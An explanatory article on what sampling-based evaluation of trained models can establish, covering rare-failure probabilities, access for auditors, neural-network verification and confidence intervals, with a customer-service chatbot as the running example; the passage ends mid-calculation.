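# Evaluating a learned model by sampling its inputs: what the samples can and cannot establish

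## What evaluation by sampling is

Evaluation by sampling means running a trained model on a limited number of inputs, scoring each output, and using the scores to infer how the model behaves on untested inputs. Benchmark accuracies, refusal rates and the error rates from trial deployments all come from this method. The reasoning is older than machine learning. Testing a fuse destroys it, so a factory tests a few from each batch and infers the quality of the rest.

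Evaluation by sampling tests a fitted model, which is a function whose parameters a training procedure has set from data. Some fitted models are simple enough to study without sampling. For a linear predictor, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds the results, the quantity of interest often has a closed form, an expression that gives its exact value from the parameters without running the model on examples. Nobody has a usable closed form for the behaviour of a large neural network, so evaluators run the network on sampled inputs and count the outcomes.

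### The model, the inputs and the scorer

An airline's support chatbot can give customers a refund rule the airline does not have. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a chatbot on Air Canada's website had suggested to Jake Moffatt that customers could apply for a bereavement fare after booking. Airline employees later told Moffatt that they could not. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), a trade-press article, puts the award at 812.02 Canadian dollars. One such conversation proves that the failure can occur, but does not show whether the chatbot misleads one customer in fifty or one in a million.

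To measure that, an evaluator has to specify a model, a distribution of inputs and a scorer. The model is a function f that takes an input x (the customer's message, plus whatever instructions and account data the company adds) and returns an output f(x). The input distribution D gives every possible input a probability. Two distributions matter in practice: the test distribution, from which the evaluator draws inputs, and the deployment distribution, which describes the inputs the model meets in use. The scorer C is the rule, person or second model that decides whether an output counts as a failure, with C = 1 for a failure and C = 0 otherwise. The failure probability is then

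$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\,C(x, f(x)) = 1\,\right].$$

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use nearly the same set-up, with a scorer that sees only the output. It checks whether the model's top choice is one particular token (a word or fragment of a word), which a computer can do unambiguously. Scoring refunds is harder, since the correct rule may depend on the fare, the date and the customer's history. *τ*-bench, a benchmark described in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), is an artificial version of this setting. It places a model in the role of an airline or shop agent, with a simulated customer, a database and policy rules. The tasks include processing refunds and returns, and typical failures include giving wrong information and breaking policy.

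In a pointwise evaluation, the evaluator runs the model on one chosen input and observes the output. On its own, the result applies only to that input. If the evaluator instead draws N inputs at random from D and the scorer flags k of the outputs, k/N is a Monte Carlo estimate of p, meaning one made by averaging over random samples.

### An average, a probability and a worst case

The airline might ask how good the chatbot's replies are overall, how likely a reply is to contain a false refund rule, or how badly it could do on the worst question anyone could type. Evidence about one of these quantities can be nearly useless for estimating another.

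An average score is the expected value of some grade, such as accuracy or a rating for helpfulness. A modest random sample is enough to estimate it, because every scored reply carries information about the average. The evaluator still has to specify which average. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the American standards agency, separates accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark from accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy over the wider population is more uncertain, because the benchmark could have contained other questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark's fixed questions but be indistinguishable over the wider population.

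A failure probability is also an average, of a score that is always 0 or 1, but it deserves separate treatment because the values of interest are often tiny. To estimate a tiny probability, a sample must be large enough, or well enough aimed, to contain failures, because a run of correct replies does little to distinguish a chatbot that errs once in a million conversations from one that errs once in a billion. Wu and Hilton point out that when p is far below 1/N, the estimate is almost always zero and cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. Such rates can still matter because, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes, wide use of a language model can turn improbable events into eventual certainties. At a less extreme rate of p = 1/10,000, an airline chatbot with 50,000 conversations a day would give out about five false refund rules daily.

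The worst case is the largest loss or error over every allowed input, however improbable. Showing that it is no worse than a given level requires a proof or exhaustive testing that covers all of those inputs, because a single untested input can be the exception. Sampling can only show that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst failure it finds. The definition does not depend on the input distribution, so the worst case suits settings where an attacker chooses the input.

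A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two image classifiers tested on small distortions of one picture. The first tolerates larger distortions before its first error, so it does better on the usual worst-case measure, but it mislabels most of the pictures within the allowed range of distortion. The second has an error closer to the original picture but makes fewer errors overall. Someone worried about a determined attacker should therefore prefer the first classifier, and someone worried about random noise should prefer the second.

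### Two sources of randomness

For a language model, f(x) can vary even when x stays the same. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software then draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likelier tokens. The model can therefore state a refund rule correctly once and incorrectly the next time it gets the same question. Test results depend on chance both in which prompts are sampled and in which outputs the model generates.

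Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, isolate the second source with the elicitation probability: the chance that one fixed prompt produces a given behaviour when the software samples the model's output. They found many prompts with small but non-zero values, below 0.01, including prompts that the model refuses on most attempts. The failure probability is the average of these values over the prompts that arrive:

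$$p = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\,p_{\text{elicit}}(x)\,\right].$$

Two chatbots with the same p can fail in different ways. Suppose one always gives a false rule on 1% of questions, say those about bereavement fares, and never on the others. Another gives a false rule in 1% of its replies to every question. Both have p = 0.01, and a test that collects one reply per question will find about as many failures in each. Asking every question ten times would tell them apart. The difference also matters to customers, because someone who is given a false rule and asks again to be sure will get the same false rule from the first chatbot, but almost always the correct one from the second.

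Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes each score as a mean for the question plus a random part that comes from sampling the answer. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes data noise (which questions the test contains) from prediction noise (which answers the model gives). Wang found that prediction noise was typically larger in comparisons between pairs of models, but the balance varies by task. NIST describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but their scores varied more from question to question. On a task about the validity of logical arguments, they were less consistent on each question, and their scores varied less between questions than on the table problems.

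Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most likely token, removes the second source. Wu and Hilton do this in their experiments. Miller advises against using it to reduce noise, because it changes what is being measured. His example is a true/false test on which the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between one third and one across the questions. The average score is 2/3 at normal temperature and 3/4 at temperature zero. If customers will use the chatbot at normal temperature, 2/3 is the relevant score, because 3/4 describes the model only at temperature zero.

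When outputs are random, the largest elicitation probability over all allowed prompts is a more informative worst case than the worst reply that could appear. Ordinary sampling gives almost any text some tiny probability, so finding the worst possible reply is trivial.

### What the evaluator can see

Pointwise evaluation requires only black-box access, which means the evaluator can run the model on inputs and see the outputs, but not the parameters or internal values. With white-box access, the evaluator can read those too. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) also describes intermediate levels of access, such as access to the probabilities from which the software draws each token. With these probabilities, when the answer is a single token, as in a multiple-choice test, the evaluator can read the elicitation probability directly instead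 of estimating it from repeated answers.

Outside evaluators seldom get much more than the minimum access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that developers often give them only black-box access, for days rather than weeks. For instance, two outside organisations had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even this access is at the developer's discretion.

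Researchers disagree about whether black-box access is enough, partly because they are concerned with different quantities. Baluta and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method needs only black-box access, because it then works on networks of any design. Their claims concern the fraction of failures under a stated distribution, which can be estimated from inputs and outputs alone. Casper and colleagues object that there are too many possible inputs for anyone to understand a system from queries alone, so evaluators guess which inputs are relevant and miss failures outside typical test sets. That objection applies to worst cases and to inputs the test distribution rarely produces.

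### When sampling is the only option

An evaluator can avoid sampling inputs by computing the answer from the model's parameters or by running the model on every input. The first method is unavailable when no usable formula exists or the developer withholds the weights. Formal verification, which tries to prove a property of a network from its parameters, is a partial exception, but Baluta and colleagues reported in 2020 that verification tools often timed out or gave inconclusive results on large networks.

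The second way is open more often than one might think. If the airline's chatbot offered a menu of 200 fixed questions and ran at temperature zero, someone could run all 200 and know its behaviour on them exactly. Free text rules this out. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of sequences of length 20 is

$$50{,}000^{20} = 5^{20} \times 10^{80} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{93}.$$

Twenty tokens is about fifteen English words, shorter than many complaints to an airline. At a billion sequences a second, running every twenty-token sequence would take about 3 × 10⁷⁷ years. Most of these sequences are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, the remaining 10²⁰ sequences would take some 3,000 years at the same speed. For comparison, Wu and Hilton ran their small models on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution to obtain reference values, which were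 still sample estimates.

### The conditions behind the guarantees

Any guarantee from sampling requires that the evaluator draw the inputs from the right distribution, draw them independently of the model, and score the outputs correctly. If any of these conditions fails, a larger sample still narrows the confidence interval, the range around an estimate that expresses sampling error, but does not correct the estimate.

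The samples should come from the distribution the claim is about, usually the deployment distribution. If the airline tests its chatbot on questions written by its own staff, it learns the failure probability for staff questions. Grieving customers may phrase things differently and ask about rarer fares. Jones and colleagues suggest that data from a beta test, a trial release to a limited group of users, can reduce this mismatch, though it cannot show how questions will change over time.

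Inputs are independent of the model if they are chosen without regard to how it answers them and the developer has not fitted the model to them. Suppose the airline runs 500 questions, corrects the chatbot on the 12 it got wrong, and runs the same 500 again. A perfect score on the second run would be little evidence of how the chatbot answers other questions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets a related requirement, that a pass should be evidence of a lasting property of the model and not of its having learned to pass. One precaution is to keep the test data from developers, as in a programme announced in July 2026 and described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Independence is also lost when testers look for failures by adjusting each prompt in light of the last reply. They may find more failures, but the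 share of failures among their prompts does not estimate p unless they know how strongly the search favoured each prompt and correct for it.

The draws should also be independent, or the usual error calculations need adjusting. Baluta and colleagues add that the model must not carry information from one trial into the next. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations would violate this condition.

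Samples are not always scored correctly. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) cites audits of *τ*-bench and related tests in which a slightly ambiguous policy rule could decide whether a run counted as a success. A scorer can also be too narrow. PYMNTS reports that in April 2025 a support bot at the software company Cursor invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device. A scorer built to check refund rules would have passed that reply. Kaur argues that a harm rate always depends on the scoring rule and on how the testers chose and ran their prompts, as well as on the model.

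When failures are rare, a scorer's mistakes can outnumber them even if its error rate is low. Suppose the chatbot gives a false refund rule in 0.1% of conversations, and the scorer catches every one but also flags 1% of the correct replies. The measured rate will settle near 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and about ten of every eleven flagged replies will be correct.

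## What can be computed exactly for a linear predictor, and why this fails for a network

Anyone who knows a linear predictor's weights and the distribution of its inputs can work out its failure probability without running it once. Take

$$f(x) = 3x_1 - 4x_2,$$

where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose that an output above some threshold t counts as a failure.

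A weighted sum of independent normal variables is also normal. The mean of f is 0, and its variance is 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. Writing Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, the failure probability is 1 − Φ(t/5). For two thresholds this gives

$$P(f > 10) = 1 - \Phi(2) \approx 0.023, \qquad P(f > 25) = 1 - \Phi(5) \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-7}.$$

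The second number takes no more work than the first. For an evaluator who can only sample, it takes far more. The Monte Carlo estimate k/N has a standard error (its standard deviation over repeated samples) of √(p(1−p)/N). Requiring this to be 10% of p gives

$$N = \frac{100\,(1-p)}{p},$$

which is about 4,300 draws for the threshold of 10 and about 350 million for the threshold of 25. A laptop can run f that many times. A chatbot that took one second per reply would need eleven years. Importance sampling, which draws more inputs from the region where failures occur and corrects for having done so, needs far fewer draws on this example.

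### Worst-case change and expected error

The weights also determine how far the output can move. Suppose each input may shift by up to 0.1, through measurement error or tampering. Shifts δ₁ and δ₂ change the output by 3δ₁ − 4δ₂, which is largest at δ₁ = 0.1 and δ₂ = −0.1:

$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le 0.1} |f(x+\delta) - f(x)| = 0.1\,(|3| + |-4|) = 0.7.$$

The limit does not depend on the starting point x, so an attacker who controls the shifts can push the output above 10 whenever f(x) is above 9.3. This has probability 1 − Φ(1.86) ≈ 0.031, while the probability of an output above 10 without an attacker is 0.023.

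Random trials are a poor way to find this maximum. If both shifts are uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, about one trial in a hundred changes the output by more than 0.63. If the predictor instead has a hundred inputs, each with weight 1, the maximum is 10 while a typical random change is about 0.6, so random trials would practically never come near the maximum.

For a model that predicts a number, a common average score is the expected squared error. Suppose the true outcome is y = wᵀx + ε, where w holds the true coefficients and ε is noise with mean 0 and variance σ², independent of x. If training produced the coefficients ŵ, the prediction misses by ε − (ŵ − w)ᵀx. Squaring this and averaging removes the cross term, which leaves

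$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y - \hat{w}^{\top}x)^2\right] = \sigma^2 + (\hat{w} - w)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,(\hat{w} - w),$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, whose mean is again zero. Say that f's weights of 3 and −4 are estimates of true values 3.1 and −3.8, and that σ² = 1. With independent inputs the expected squared error is 1 + 0.1² + 0.2² = 1.05. If the inputs had a correlation of 0.9 it would be 1.086, and at −0.9 only 1.014. The same errors in the coefficients cost more or less depending on which inputs arrive.

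In practice w is unknown, but we can average the error over possible training sets. With normal inputs and n training examples, ordinary least squares with d coefficients has an expected squared error that exceeds the noise variance σ² by σ²d/(n − d − 1), provided n exceeds d + 1. For two coefficients and 103 examples, the excess is 2% of the noise variance.

### Reading the coefficients, and sampling in their place

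The coefficient 3 means that raising x₁ by one raises the output by 3, whatever the values of x₁ and x₂. Someone who knows that f is a weighted sum of its inputs can recover both weights with black-box access by running f at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Those two runs determine the output for every input only because the form of the function is known, and nobody knows anything comparably simple about a large network.

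LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for explaining complex models, use samples to produce numbers that resemble linear coefficients. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, starts from one input. It generates altered copies of that input, runs the model on each, gives the closest copies the most weight and fits a small linear model to the results. Applied to f, it would return roughly 3 and −4 for any input. For a curved function, the coefficients depend on the input, how much the copies differ from it and which copies are randomly generated.

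SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, takes the difference between one output and the average output and divides it among the input features. A feature's share is the change in the expected output when its value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. For f at the input (2, 1), the shares are 6 and −4, which add up to the output of 2. An exact calculation for an arbitrary model has to consider every subset of the features, and 30 features have about a billion subsets. Common versions therefore sample the subsets and fill in the unknown features from sampled data. An explanation of either kind that is accurate for one input can be misleading for another.

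### Adding one hidden layer

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Putting f through one such unit and adding a second gives a network with a single hidden layer:

$$g(x) = \max(0,\; 3x_1 - 4x_2) + \max(0,\; 4x_1 + 3x_2).$$

Each unit is either on or off, so g consists of four linear pieces.

| First unit | Second unit | g(x) |
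|---|---|---|
| on | on | 7x₁ − x₂ |
| on | off | 3x₁ − 4x₂ |
| off | on | 4x₁ + 3x₂ |
| off | off | 0 |

The effect of x₁ is now 7, 3, 4 or 0, depending on the input. The probability that g exceeds 10 is still computable, but only piece by piece. The two sums inside the units happen to be independent, because their weight vectors are perpendicular, and the calculation comes to

$$P(g > 10) = [1 - \Phi(2)] + \Phi(\sqrt{2})\,[1 - \Phi(\sqrt{2})] \approx 0.023 + 0.072 = 0.095.$$

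The first term covers the pieces where one unit is on, and the second covers the piece where both are on. With less convenient weights and more inputs, each piece requires computing the probability that a normal vector lands inside a many-sided region, and that probability generally has no simple formula.

The number of pieces is a bigger obstacle. One layer of k units on d inputs can produce up to

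$$\sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{k}{j}$$

of them. For two inputs that is 56 pieces with ten units and 5,051 with a hundred. For a hundred inputs and a hundred units it is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and a second layer can cut each piece again. Even networks that count as tiny today are far beyond listing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions and have five inputs and 300 ReLU units. Those units have 2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰ on/off patterns, although most of the patterns correspond to no input. Researchers have derived approximations from the weights for some networks, notably ones with random weights, but these are not exact answers for a trained one.

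### Why exact answers are hard in general

Formal verification starts from a region of inputs and a property that the output should have there. The basic question is whether any input in the region violates the property. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, illustrate it with a network of two ReLU units:

$$y = -\max(0,\; 4x_1 - x_2) + 7\max(0,\; -2x_1 + 3x_2).$$

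The output y should never be negative when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The input (1, 0) gives y = −4, which disproves this property but doesn't show how common violations are. The pieces here are few enough to check by hand, and y is negative exactly when x₂ < 9x₁/11, which covers 41% of the square.

Even the yes-or-no question is NP-hard. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) cites Katz and colleagues (2017) for this result. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large family of search problems for which nobody has found an algorithm that is fast on every case. One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark that turns 3-SAT formulas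 into networks with one hidden layer, where each input lies between 0 and 1 and stands for a variable.

A simple version of the construction gives each clause its own ReLU unit. For the clause above, max(0, c − a − b) equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Two more units per variable compute a − max(0, 2a − 1), which is zero only when a is 0 or 1. The formula has a solution if and only if some input makes all these quantities zero. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore be used to decide quickly whether any 3-SAT formula has a solution.

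This concerns the hardest cases, and particular networks can be much easier. In the 2025 competition, three tools solved all 100 instances of this benchmark, whose formulas have up to 100 variables.

Counting the violating inputs, or measuring their volume when inputs are continuous, is harder still. It is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. Marzari and colleagues observe that listing every safe region is no easier, because a complete list would also give the count. Unless P = NP, no fast deterministic algorithm can even guarantee an answer within a constant factor of the true count. For inputs drawn uniformly from the region, the failure probability p is the violating share of the volume, so computing p exactly is just as hard.

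An exact method runs a verifier on the region, halves the region if it contains both safe and violating inputs, and repeats until every part is entirely safe or entirely violating. Each step may require solving an NP-hard problem. On the two-unit network above, the boundary is a diagonal line, so the boxes along it stay mixed until the halving reaches the limits of machine precision. Marzari and colleagues instead sample inputs from each part, which yields a certificate that holds with a stated confidence.

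### What verifiers can handle now

Verifiers save work by bounding many inputs at once, and they rely heavily on the worst-case formula for a linear predictor. If each input to g can move by up to 0.1 from the point (2, −1), the sum inside the first unit stays between 9.3 and 10.7, and the sum inside the second between 4.3 and 5.7. Both sums stay positive, so both units are on throughout this box, where g equals 7x₁ − x₂ and can change by at most 0.1 × (7 + 1) = 0.8. Adding up the two units' separate ranges would give a looser limit of 1.4, because it ignores that a shift in x₂ that raises one sum lowers the other. Carrying linear expressions through the network avoids this looser limit.

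When a unit could be on or off within the box, the tool replaces the bent ReLU with one straight line above it and another below, which gives linear upper and lower limits on the output. If these limits are too loose to settle the question, the tool splits the problem, for instance into the unit's on and off cases, and tries again on each part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools combine these linear limits with repeated splitting and run on graphics processors.

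The competition's main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. A tool that two Stony Brook researchers had built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code came second, with 3,108. These totals partly reflect the choice of problems, since SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, solved 1,551 instances.

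The 2025 results, which Kaulen and colleagues break down by benchmark, show more clearly what makes a problem hard. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances with a limit of about two minutes each; in earlier work, some had taken days or never finished. On VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances, which ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to all of them. It solved only 125 of 200 instances on two small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, partly because the benchmark's designers had removed the instances that a simple method could already prove. But the transformers are also harder to verify because their operations are more complicated than ReLUs.

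Ladner and colleagues also report a larger trial on six image classifiers trained to make proofs easier. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image to determine whether any small change to the pixels could alter a correct answer, with 10,000 test images for each classifier. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, including 14% of those for the worst-affected classifier. One classifier labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly, but the tool could certify only 66.0% as both correct and stable under changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value. Each certificate covers every allowed change to one image, but the 66.0% is a Monte Carlo estimate of the rate for new images.

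A proof also depends on the software that produces it. On one 2025 image benchmark with 200 instances, the organisers' strict scoring credited the tool NNV with proving the property on 190 instances and α,β-CROWN with finding counterexamples on 29. At least 19 instances therefore had two contradictory answers that both earned points. Rounding caused the contradictions. When the organisers accepted counterexamples that came within a millionth of violating the property, they penalised 19 of NNV's proofs.

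SobolBox, another entrant, uses sampling instead of proof. It runs the network on spread-out inputs, searches near the inputs that gave the most extreme outputs, and may report a property as true if it finds no violation. On the 100 instances built from 3-SAT formulas, it gave 10 correct answers and 33 that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

The 2026 main track includes no models that generate text. The closest benchmark is safeNLP, which tests small sentence classifiers, including one that detects when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 safeNLP instances, proving 433 and finding counterexamples for the other 647. The classifiers have 128 hidden units and take 30 numbers as input. A separate language model computes those numbers from each sentence, and the proofs do not cover it.

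### What an exact answer takes for granted

The value P(f > 25) = 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ depends on the assumed input distribution, and the probabilities of rarer failures are more sensitive to that assumption. If the inputs' standard deviation were 1.1 instead of 1, P(f > 10) would rise from 0.023 to 0.035, while P(f > 25) would rise almost tenfold. Independent inputs spread evenly between −√3 and √3 have the same mean and variance as standard normal ones, but f could then never exceed 7√3 ≈ 12.1, so P(f > 25) would be zero. Evaluators have to estimate the shape of the distribution from data, and data on its extremes are scarce. Worst-case proofs avoid this problem, but Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli note that a single improbable violation then makes a whole region fail.

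An exact answer is also less useful when the property it concerns differs from the one we care about. In safeNLP, the property should cover all sentences with the same meaning as a given sentence, but the benchmark approximates these with a box around the vectors that represent some generated rewordings. Other rewordings can fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence. For the airline's chatbot, nobody has written "contains a false refund rule" as a formula over the model's outputs.

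An exact formula can still be hard to interpret. Suppose x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.999. The predictors −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ and 3x₁ − 4x₂ would then give nearly the same outputs. Their difference would have a standard deviation of 0.16, compared with about 1 for the outputs themselves. Yet the weight on x₁ is negative in the first predictor and positive in the second. The sign of that weight is therefore a poor guide to how the output changes when x₁ rises in practice, since x₂ nearly always rises with it. In a linear model with 5,000 correlated features, each coefficient gives the exact effect of changing one feature while the other 4,999 stay fixed, a change that may never occur in the data.

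## Estimating an average and its uncertainty

Suppose the airline draws 1,000 customer questions at random, runs its chatbot once on each and finds that 30 of the answers state a false refund rule. The Monte Carlo estimate of the failure probability is then 3%. Another 1,000 questions would probably give a slightly different count, so the airline also needs to report how far off the estimate could be.

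### The standard error

The formula √(p(1 − p)/N), which gave the standard error for the linear predictor, follows from the variance of a single score. Write Zᵢ for the score of reply i, so that the estimate p̂ is the average of the N scores. Each Zᵢ has expected value p, so the estimate does too. Each Zᵢ also has variance p(1 − p). Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum has variance Np(1 − p), and dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N². This gives

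$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N},$$

and the standard error is its square root.

Using 3% for the unknown p, the airline's standard error is √(0.03 × 0.97/1000) ≈ 0.0054, or 0.54 percentage points. For graded scores, such as helpfulness ratings, the variance of the grades replaces p(1 − p).

Chance deviations partly cancel, so the typical deviation of the sum grows only as √N. The average divides that sum by N, so its error falls as 1/√N, and halving the error takes four times as many questions. At a failure rate of 3%, an interval of plus or minus 0.1 percentage points would take about 112,000 questions.

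The formula does not depend on the number of model parameters or input dimensions. However complicated the network is, each run contributes a single 0 or 1, whose variance is at most 1/4. Methods that cover the input space systematically need more points as the number of inputs grows. A grid with ten values per input needs 10⁵ points for five inputs and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred, while 1,000 random draws give the same standard error in both cases if p is the same. A larger model only increases the computation needed for each run.

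### Four intervals for 30 failures in 1,000

The simplest 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 1.9% to 4.1%. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution. If the airline repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true p. People often mistake the 95% for the probability that p lies in this particular interval.

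This interval computes the standard error from the estimated rate, which is itself uncertain. The Wilson interval instead keeps every candidate value of p that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the observed rate:

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2N} \pm \frac{z}{2N}\sqrt{4N\hat{p}(1-\hat{p}) + z^2}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{N}}.$$

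For 30 failures in 1,000, this gives an interval of 2.1% to 4.3%. The interval extends further above 3% than below it because a higher failure rate would have a larger standard error.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation. Its upper end is the value of p at which 30 or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower end is the value at which 30 or more failures would have that same probability. This gives an interval of 2.0% to 4.3%. The method produces an interval that contains the true p at least 95% of the time, for every p and every N. Because failures come in whole numbers, the interval usually contains p more than 95% of the time and is slightly wider than it needs to be.

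Hoeffding's inequality requires even less. For independent scores between 0 and 1, whatever their distribution,

$$\Pr\left(|\hat{p} - p| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives ε = √(ln 40/2N) ≈ 0.043, which is plus or minus 4.3 points.

| Method | 95% interval | What it assumes besides independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate ± 1.96 standard errors | 1.9% to 4.1% | Averages are nearly normal, and the estimated standard error is accurate |
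| Wilson | 2.1% to 4.3% | Counts are nearly normal |
| Clopper-Pearson | 2.0% to 4.3% | Scores are 0 or 1 |
| Hoeffding | 0% to 7.3% | Scores lie between 0 and 1 |

Hoeffding's interval is so wide because the same limit has to hold when p is 50%, where the scores vary most. To make it as narrow as Wilson's, the airline would need about 16,000 questions instead of 1,000. Near 50%, it is only about 40% wider than the simple interval. Hoeffding's interval is useful for graded scores, to which the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson formulas do not apply, and in proofs that have to hold at every sample size.

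### When samples are small

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true value. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, and for each one simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). At 100 questions, the simple 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed scores, also fell short. Wilson intervals came close to the stated coverage at every size, as did Bayesian intervals that start by treating all accuracies as equally likely.

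The simple interval is less reliable for rare failures than an average over all accuracies suggests. If the true failure rate is 3% and the test has 100 questions, the binomial probabilities imply that the interval contains 3% only about 80% of the time. The sample has a 19% chance of containing one failure or none, and the interval then ends below 3%. The Wilson interval contains the true rate about 97% of the time.

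More recent simulations support using the Wilson interval. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends it for a single pass rate on 15 to 100 questions and warns against the bootstrap at these sizes because its intervals were almost always too narrow.

Miller, by contrast, recommends standard errors based on the CLT and applies them to HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. But he and Bowyer and colleagues disagree less than the title of their paper suggests. Miller justifies the method for large numbers of questions and advises that new tests contain at least 1,000. Bowyer and colleagues accept it for thousands of independent questions. Both want every score to come with an error bar that accounts for groups of related questions and for comparisons between models tested on the same questions. They disagree about tests with tens or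 hundreds of questions, which are common because expert-written questions are expensive. For pass/fail scores there is little reason to use the simple interval even on large tests, since Wilson's is almost as easy to compute and no worse.

### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far treat each question as a separate draw. Suppose instead that the airline's 1,000 questions come from 200 customers who asked five each. A chatbot that misunderstands one customer's fare may get all five replies wrong, so five replies to one customer carry less information than replies to five customers. If every group has m scores and any two scores in a group have correlation ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

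$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With five questions per customer and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is √3, and the airline's standard error rises from 0.54 to 0.93 points.

Miller gives a formula for groups of any size, which estimates the correlation from the scores themselves:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \ne i}(s_{i,c} - \bar{s})(s_{j,c} - \bar{s}).$$

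Here s_{i,c} is the score on question i in group c, and s̄ is the overall average. The extra term is large when scores in the same group tend to be above or below average together. Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On the reading test RACE-H, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51 points.

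The correction for clustering is reliable only with enough groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, Miller's clustered intervals contained the true value less often than stated when data were scarce. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own accuracy reached the stated coverage at every dataset size.

Rewordings of one question form a group too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions, with all their paraphrases, to compute uncertainty. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

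Some variation does not shrink as the evaluator adds questions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) identifies the choice of temperature and scoring method as sources of such variation. A test at one temperature with one scorer may have a tiny standard error and still give a different result from a test with other settings, so the paper recommends reporting how the result changes across settings.

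### Comparing two versions on the same questions

Suppose the airline tries a new version of its chatbot on the same 1,000 questions and finds 20 failures instead of 30. If the two tests had used separate questions, the variances would add, and the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.03 \times 0.97 + 0.02 \times 0.98}{1000}} \approx 0.0070.$$

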